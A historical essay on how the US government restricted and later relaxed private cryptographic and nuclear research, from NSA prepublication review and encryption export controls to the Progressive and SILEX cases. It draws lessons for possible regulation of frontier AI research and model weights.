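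The NSA proposed a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence. The group rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. Inman had similarly told the House subcommittee in March that regulation would not work unless the people it covered had agreed to it.

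The group's final report, *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning 1981), recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could decline to take part, or take part and ignore the advice.

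Davida wrote the only dissent, opposing any restraint. He argued that in computer science nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that a programmer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

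### Voluntary review in practice

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through voluntary review. The NSA thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. No censorship law followed, so Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true.

On these figures, review looks like a workable compromise. Researchers kept the final decision, and the NSA saw a good part of a field that produced fewer than a hundred papers a year. But two years later Pierce judged that the system had failed, and quoted the journalist James Bamford's description of it as "all but officially ignored". That description is hard to reconcile with 46 papers. Perhaps a few institutions supplied many of them, since MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography research anyway. In that case, review mostly covered researchers who were already willing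 to cooperate.

NSA officials had their own doubts about voluntary review. They worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. They also disliked authors sending a manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time, because other people would already have copies by the time the agency objected.

In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Merkle, who by then worked at the company, on fast encryption methods that could run as ordinary software. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government controls on cryptography, and Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

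Critics can fairly call a system ineffective if one reviewer with a copy can defeat it. They usually explain this by saying that refusal had no consequences. That is true of a professor with a secure job and an NSF grant, but it is less convincing for Xerox, which had government business to protect and did what the NSA asked. Xerox is probably a better guide than Davida to how frontier AI companies would respond.

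Wallerstein warned that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers and an agency with enough expertise to judge their papers. AI research as a whole is far larger, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a government could plausibly review their work in a similar way.

These episodes show that American researchers could reject the NSA's advice without being prosecuted, and that a public outcry could help to end a secrecy order within two months. They do not establish how often either happened, because Davida and Nicolai are well known for having gone to the press. The House Committee on Government Operations hearings also list Howard Aiken, whose cryptographic invention came under a secrecy order on the NSA's behalf. Officials denied his claim for compensation in 1971, and nine years later the Defense Department could no longer determine why.

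The cases also do not show whether publication did the damage the NSA feared. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases of harm, but he could not describe them in public. Decades later he told *Stanford Magazine* that he should have worried less about the academics' work and instead asked how soon they could make their encryption systems available (Sean 2015, *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

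The NSA had failed to control research, but according to the history *export control*, officials soon realised that they could still restrict the use of encryption products through export licences, and this reduced the products' use inside the United States as well as abroad.

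## Encryption export controls and their relaxation, 1991 to 2000

In the early 1990s, American export law classed encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell it inside the United States but needed a State Department licence to send it abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, found that the government wanted these rules to delay the spread of strong encryption. They were also meant to help it watch and influence what companies were developing, since an exporter had to explain its product to get a licence.

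Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs could avoid munitions licensing if they used keys of 40 bits or fewer with one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4. The State Department checked each program by sending the company test data and a key, then comparing the company's result with the correct one. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions. The foreign offices of American firms could usually get licences for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit cipher, but this practice was not written into any regulation.

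The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate also found a 40-bit key, using one $83,000 graphics computer. That computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

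### Weaker encryption at home

The export limit also weakened products that Americans bought. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and many built a single exportable version of a program to avoid marketing and supporting two.

Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The boxed version offered 128-bit keys, but Netscape limited the internet version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew and cared enough to do so.

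The rules also affected software that officials did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, could also encrypt messages. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities, which the rules exempted in principle.

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad to some extent, because American products dominated the market and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. But few people used encryption in the United States either, so it was hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the controls rather than lack of interest. The major powers made their own ciphers, which American export controls could not prevent.

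### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, to an internet discussion system that foreigners could read. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible illegal export. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet. On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving reasons and warned against inferring a change of policy, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

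In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested that the government might have feared a court ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. The government had failed to stop PGP, but it had put the program's author through three years of legal danger without having to defend the export rules in court.

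Philip Karn, a software engineer, tested the rules more deliberately. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a "defense article".

Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the code but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He refused to examine whether exporting the disk would harm national security, which he considered a question for the President. He held that treating the book and the disk differently was rational because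 Karn admitted that typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had since changed.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that used DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement chip called Clipper. It had a stronger, 80-bit cipher, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), AT&T recalled its original scramblers and switched to Clipper, and the government agreed to buy many of the Clipper models. The government also promised to let companies export products containing the chip.

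The government used both export licences and its own purchases to try to absorb private encryption work. AT&T responded much as Xerox did in 1989, when Xerox withheld a paper at the NSA's request.

Before a conversation, each Clipper chip sent a 128-bit field for wiretappers. The field held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the conversation's 80-bit key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum calculated from other data to detect errors. Agents could decrypt the field, read the serial number, and ask two escrow agencies for their shares of the chip's key. With both shares, they could recover the conversation key and listen.

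Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied a related device that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip would decrypt a message only if it came with a valid field. But the chip did not have the sender's serial number or key, so it could only test the field's checksum, which was 16 bits long and had 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that he could try made-up fields until one passed, after roughly that many attempts, and then send it with his message. The receiver would decrypt the message normally, but a wiretapper would get nothing useful from the field.

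*The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in 1994. Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish it, but Blaze's managers defended him, and the NSA took it good-naturedly. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and the plan required customers to buy special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on Clipper.

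### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper explaining it, or instructions in English. He sued, and the department conceded in 1995 that he could publish the paper.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that requiring a licence to publish source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline once a case went to the President, and were not subject to review by a court. The majority stressed that it was not calling all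 software expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting source code was usually more like supplying a tool than speaking, though he accepted that Bernstein might have a valid claim about his own academic use.

In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before the hearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

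Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in his case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges said national security can outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's interest. They sent the case back to the lower court to examine the new export rules.

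Neither decision settles whether the Constitution protects the publication of an AI model's weights. Computers use weights directly, and people cannot read them as programmers read source code. Weights are similar in this way to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, on which the Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion. A company could argue that researchers study published weights and need them to check one another's work. It would have to prove this, as Bernstein did with statements from cryptographers.

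Even if the company won that point, it would be roughly where Junger was in 2000. Its speech would be protected, but the government could still regulate it by showing that the danger was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The government could also write a better licensing rule than the one Bernstein challenged, with short deadlines and court review. It never argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, but it might well argue that about a model that could help someone build a weapon. A company that keeps its weights secret has an even weaker free-speech claim, since it is not trying to publish anything.

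### From the Munitions List to the January 2000 rule

Congress ordered the National Research Council's study in a 1994 defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). In May 1996 the council's committee recommended that the government relax the export controls but keep some of them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and to export stronger products to approved foreign companies that agreed to provide decrypted information when the law required it. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

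Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without classified information. The finding was significant because these members had seen some of the secrets, whereas academics in 1979 had to take Inman's word that the danger was real.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For two years from January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products after a government review if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to key escrow.

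The transfer loosened controls less than it appeared to. As the Ninth Circuit noted, Commerce denied encryption software its usual exemptions for published work, fundamental research and products already available abroad. Posting a program online still counted as an export unless the publisher prevented foreigners from accessing it. Printed code remained exempt from the controls, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that a computer could easily scan.

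In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. EFF announced that the machine had taken less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. It tested more than 88 billion keys a second, about 100,000 times as many as the MIT student's computer, and found the right one after searching roughly a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 13 seconds. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers found another DES key in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

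Two months after the first test, the Clinton administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most countries after one review, without having to promise anything about key recovery. Banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in more than 40 countries could buy stronger products. The rule took effect at the end of 1998.

The largest change came on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they told the government where to find it. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, wrote that the industry regarded the rule as a victory after a long struggle. (Both worked at Sun Microsystems, which had products to export.)

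### Why the government gave way

Commercial demand probably did most to end the controls. The government lifted them first on products that banks and online merchants needed, then on products for ordinary customers. Companies had been complaining for years, but the growth of internet commerce gave them many more allies. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the restrictions. The committee had pointed out in 1996 that the reasons for exempting banks would soon apply to shops, manufacturers and their customers.

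The argument from foreign supply was weaker than companies claimed, at least in 1996. A survey by the company Trusted Information Systems counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But when the National Research Council committee read brochures for some of the foreign products, it found serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key, though it had no reason to think comparable American products were better. A government study found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Foreign competition was still a believable threat, because an American company could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which could then add its own.

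Litigation explains part of the January 2000 rule well. The administration announced its plans in September 1999, four months after losing to Bernstein, and the new treatment of published source code met many of Bernstein's and Junger's objections. But both cases concerned source code, and neither gave companies the right to export finished products, so the courts probably helped academics and volunteer programmers more than Microsoft.

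Clipper's flaw embarrassed the government, and after the DES machine, officials could no longer credibly tell companies that 56-bit keys were enough. But the machine also gave them less reason to restrict 56-bit products, because the NSA could presumably break them too. This does not explain why officials then allowed 128-bit keys, which no such machine could break.

The remaining possibility is that intelligence agencies no longer needed the controls because they had found other ways to get information. Blaze points out that investigators can often get unencrypted messages or keys from the computers at either end. In the wiretap report he cites, police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But these are police figures from about a decade after the rule. According to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography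 Policy*, the intelligence agencies expected to lose sources because of commercial encryption. Access by other means therefore better explains why the government did not bring the controls back than why it relaxed them.

The commercial pressure to relax export controls might be weaker for frontier AI. Encryption companies had to export their software to serve foreign customers, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model over the internet without exporting the weights.

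### What remained after 2000

The January 2000 rule did not deregulate encryption completely. According to the Sixth Circuit, the amended rules still generally required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, unless an exception applied. Companies also had to submit many products for review, so the government could still see what they were developing even after it had largely given up on delaying them. Encryption software still has its own export rules.

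The old limits also left weak encryption in software, which still put Americans at risk 15 years after the government dropped the limits. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the 512-bit RSA keys that the 1990s rules had allowed for export. By then, breaking such a key took hours and about $100 of rented computing.

The NSA also ran a programme to influence commercial encryption standards and put weaknesses into products, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Suspicion centred on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and the US standards agency had published in 2006. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator relied on two published constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose them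 could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number, but the standards agency advised against using the generator in 2013 and withdrew it in 2014.

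## Nuclear research from self-censorship to partial declassification

The American government took over much of nuclear physics, which it never did with academic cryptography. Physicists wanted secrecy before officials did. A handful of them tried and failed to stop publication in the spring of 1939, when officials had barely noticed the subject.

### Szilard's plan and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, began looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected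 that he wanted to make money from the patents. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

After German scientists discovered fission in late 1938, physicists needed to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by preparing for it.

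On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He said he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had meanwhile estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked withholding the result but agreed to accept a majority vote. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British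 physicists supported the plan, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, agreed to take part.

The French refused in early April. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees without senior posts. They feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had got the result first, so secrecy seemed too late. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments.

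Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. That seems generous, since the French had published their first result before they received the plan, but a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might well have persuaded them to hold back the second.

### Breit's committee and the Soviet reaction

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose careers would suffer if they could not publish. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer replied that the physicists could censor themselves if they liked.

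Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to design a reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement that Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had made, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon a candidate for a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper but complied after a senior colleague asked him to. Later that year German scientists overestimated carbon's neutron absorption, rejected it as a moderator, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

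In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's history of the bomb, dates the proposal to April, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee circulated each paper by post, released the harmless ones, and promised to publish the rest eventually under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that December and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference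 (2021).

Breit's scheme probably worked because circumstances had changed, since it offered authors much the same protection as Szilard's. The German army was defeating France, and the main foreign competitors had already stopped publishing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier.

The silence also drew Soviet attention. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov heard that a referee had advised against giving him a Stalin Prize because foreign scientists showed no interest in his discovery about uranium. He looked through British and American journals and found that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped appearing in them. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. By October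 another physicist, Igor Kurchatov, had agreed to lead the Soviet project. The letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work. But if AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, a rival state could draw the same conclusion, probably sooner than the nearly two years it took in this case.

### Absorption under the Manhattan Project

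The US Army's Manhattan Project, established in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb, worked mainly through contractors. The University of Chicago ran reactor research, the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The scientists remained on university payrolls, while the government owned the plants, set the aims and decided who could know what.

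Most workers learned only what their own job required. Barely twenty civilian and military officials had formal access to information from every part of the project, according to the House committee. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that its scientists discuss problems across divisions.

The government also tried to screen people, with poor results at first. In August 1940 an Army intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. He called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and reported that Szilard was very pro-German, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard was terrified of the Germans. The project employed both men anyway.

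Secretary of War Henry Stimson said after Hiroshima that everyone on the project, in science and industry, had to assign their inventions in the field to their government. The Patent Office gave numbers to 25 of the project's applications but did not keep the documents, which stayed in sealed packages with the wartime research office and later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Officials reviewed all 25 in 1979 and found that each still contained Restricted Data.

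Physicists accepted secrecy during a war against Germany, which they feared was also building an atomic bomb. They also got equipment that no university could have bought. As long as investors keep funding their data centres, AI companies would need less from a government than Fermi did.

### The Smyth Report and the two Atomic Energy Acts

On 12 August 1945, six days after the Hiroshima bombing, the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the basic science and how the project had worked. The House committee notes that the technical specifications remained secret, including even the fundamental physical properties of the heavy elements. The report also served as a guide to censorship, because project scientists could safely discuss its contents but risked prosecution if they went further.

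The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. University physicists could still study nuclei, but a company could work on nuclear power only under contract or licence from the AEC, and nobody could patent an invention useful solely for making fissionable material or weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and apply for permits to see some secret data. The government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

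The 1954 Act, unlike the patent secrecy law, does not let inventors avoid scrutiny by keeping their inventions as trade secrets. The House committee explains that anyone who makes an invention useful in producing fissionable material or atomic energy, and does not seek a patent, must send the government a full description within six months. No comparable general duty covers AI inventions.

### Magazine censorship and centrifuges, 1950 to 1973

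In March 1950 the AEC told *Scientific American* to stop printing an article by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, about the hydrogen bomb. The presses were already running, so an AEC officer supervised the burning of 3,000 copies, and the editors removed several technical sentences. The publisher, Gerard Piel, objected that the deleted material was already public, but he complied, so no court considered whether the AEC had the power to censor the article.

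Centrifuges were a harder problem because the best ones were foreign. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. The AEC worried that a country could hide such a plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) collects studies in which officials warned that building one secretly would "Not be too Difficult". German prisoners had helped the Soviet Union solve problems that had stopped the wartime American centrifuge project. The West German and Dutch programmes were commercial and entirely open in the late 1950s, and Brazil had already bought several machines. According to the Archive, American classification risked becoming irrelevant.

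From 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to keep gas centrifuge technology secret (Burr, *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*). In a 1964 memo, published in Wellerstein's *The Centrifuge Conundrum (1964/1968)* (2012), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara admitted to the AEC's chairman that controls could "only retard, not prevent" its spread. McNamara thought the delay worthwhile. He wanted to keep the American work secret, fund it well enough to keep pace with foreign work, and guarantee other countries a supply of nuclear fuel so that they had less reason to enrich their own uranium.

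American companies suffered much of the harm from this secrecy. In November 1968 an industry lobbyist told the AEC's chairman that companies thought the agency's suppression of private centrifuge work was contrary to the American way of doing business. That day the commissioners had discussed relaxing the secrecy, because the Europeans and Japanese were developing enrichment regardless. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created a centrifuge company, Urenco, in 1971. Two years later Abajian and Fishman, of the American company Electro-Nucleonics, wrote that three ageing government plants still produced all the enriched uranium and would soon be unable to meet demand.

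### KMS Fusion

Fusion, the reaction used in hydrogen bombs, releases energy by joining light nuclei. In the late 1960s researchers in several countries were trying to heat fusion fuel with lasers, and the United States allowed them to do it openly. The AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) left unclassified both heating an isolated mass of fuel and holding fuel in place with magnetic fields. But it classified compressing the fuel by inertial pressure from outside, because hydrogen bombs depend on compression.

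Keith Brueckner, a physicist in San Diego, crossed that line while working on an AEC grant. He described what happened in an oral history, Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008). His calculations showed that a laser would vaporise the surface of a small fuel sphere, and that the pressure would crush the rest inwards. He took the idea to KMS Industries, a private company where he was a consultant. In 1969 AEC security officers told him the work was classified and he must stop. He and the company's head, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the AEC, whose chairman eventually let them continue with private money.

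Siegel set up KMS Fusion in Michigan with about 40 scientists. Brueckner's papers suggest that staff had to be American citizens who had not worked on military lasers, though he did not remember either condition. In 1972 scientists at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, published a paper on laser compression. Brueckner had no warning and was upset, because classification had kept him from saying some of the same things. A patent he applied for in 1970 was not issued until 1981.

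Brueckner recalled that the AEC was strict but reasonable and delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time seem less friendly. The company's ideas were also not purely private, since Brueckner had known how hydrogen bombs worked since consulting at Los Alamos in 1953. He accepted that this knowledge had probably influenced him but rejected a charge of theft.

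KMS Fusion announced in May 1974 that its lasers had compressed fuel pellets and apparently produced fusion neutrons, as Physics Today reported in *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). But the company had underestimated the laser energy needed for ignition by a factor of about a thousand, and investors lost interest. Siegel collapsed while testifying to Congress in March 1975 and died the next day. By 1976 the company was working on laser fusion under a government contract, which it fulfilled, according to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978). Secrecy rules made private fusion research harder, but the difficulty of reaching ignition probably did more to turn KMS into a contractor.

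### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles. Wilson notes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, that one of these articles was by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the bomb. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent Morland's article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

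Government lawyers argued that the "born secret" rule covered even facts from public sources if Morland had combined them in a revealing new way. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information, and that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague and did not expressly ban publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March to stop the magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and skilled scientists, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

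This reasoning is weak because it gives little weight to how likely the harm is. If a tiny chance of catastrophe is enough, almost any technical paper looks too dangerous to publish, and a government could make the same argument about research on frontier AI. Warren could at least rely on a statute that specifically covered the subject. He called this the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

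In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction. The magazine paid about $250,000 in legal costs, and the government prosecuted nobody.

The lawsuit had also given away information. Public sources contained several possible bomb designs, but a government consultant swore in an open affidavit that Morland had gone further than anyone else in identifying the real one. The Department of Energy nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked, because the courts had enforced it. When a congressman suggested that the threat of prosecution mattered more than the law itself, a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true". Officials also acknowledged that they could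 not require people without clearances to submit their work in advance. They were able to block the article for six months only because people with copies, including the editors of *The Progressive*, had sent them one.

### SILEX

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers in 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to the process in 1996. In June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy classified parts of it as Restricted Data, although neither government had produced the information. The Department of Energy called the classification "non-adversarial", and the owners did not object, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001).

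They had good reasons to cooperate. The two governments had signed an agreement in 2000 so that the companies could develop the process in America, and a commercial plant would need a federal licence. Classification could also keep competitors away from the technology. An executive of LIS Technologies, another laser-enrichment company, told Science Times (2025) that the company expected officials to classify its work once it had proved the process, and that it was already converting a building to handle secret data.

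Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was the only privately generated information the government had ever classified under the Act. The head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one similar laser process, and a predecessor recalled KMS Fusion. In 1972 the AEC told anyone working on isotope separation to report a successful method so that it could give them guidance on secrecy. Nobody seems to have published a full list of such cases, so the famous ones may not be typical.

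Development of SILEX continued after it was classified. Regulators licensed a plant in North Carolina in 2012, but its backers did not build it. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* says that in October 2025 the process reached readiness level 6, which roughly means a working prototype in realistic conditions. Weak demand for enriched uranium after the 2011 Fukushima accident explains part of the delay, and it is hard to tell how much secrecy added to it.

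### What the government opened, and why

The government relaxed nuclear secrecy piecemeal. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed the programme that became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. By the time of a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the AEC had declassified most of its literature on reactors. It wanted to win allies and sell American reactors, and it could do neither while hiding how the reactors worked. Scientists at Geneva even described how to extract plutonium, a bomb material, from used fuel.

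At a second Geneva conference in 1958, the United States and Britain declassified their research on controlled fusion using magnetic fields. Their machines were far from producing power and seemed to have little military use. Kurchatov had also described Soviet experiments in a lecture in England two years earlier, so secrecy mostly kept Western scientists from learning from one another. Laser compression stayed secret because it was closely related to weapons, so KMS Fusion had to ask permission.

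The broadest declassification came after the Cold War, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an Openness Initiative in 1993 that released information on nuclear tests, plutonium stocks and much of laser fusion. Fusion scientists wanted technology released, environmentalists wanted environmental data and arms controllers wanted stockpile figures, according to a Secrecy News (2021) review of Wellerstein's book. O'Leary's successors could not take back what she had released, but they went back to releasing much less.

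Declassified documents are not always released to the public. The Energy Department finished a history of American weapons-grade uranium in 1997 and declassified it in early 2001, but was still refusing to release it that June. Weapon designs and important details of centrifuge and laser enrichment remain secret.

### Did nuclear secrecy work?

Counting the states that never built a bomb cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of controls on materials, or from many governments' decisions that they did not want one. People often credit secrecy with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but the United States controlled materials at the same time. Stimson said in 1945 that the wartime allies had tried to secure uranium ore as well as patents, and international inspectors later began accounting for fissionable material in most countries.

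The withheld carbon measurement is the best example in favor of controlling information. German scientists might have built a reactor sooner if they had read it, but they would still have needed pure enough graphite, a great deal of uranium and far more money than their government gave them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, so secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by a few years at most.

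India's first nuclear test, in 1974, resulted largely from a failure to control materials. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which used American heavy water. India's scientists had learned much of the relevant chemistry from open sources, but without the reactor they would have had no plutonium to extract.

Pakistan's bomb is better evidence that information matters. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco's programme in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them, along with parts from European suppliers, to enrich uranium. The technology later spread to Iran and North Korea. The allies' secrecy agreement failed to stop Khan, but he would have had little reason to steal the designs if they had been easy to work out.

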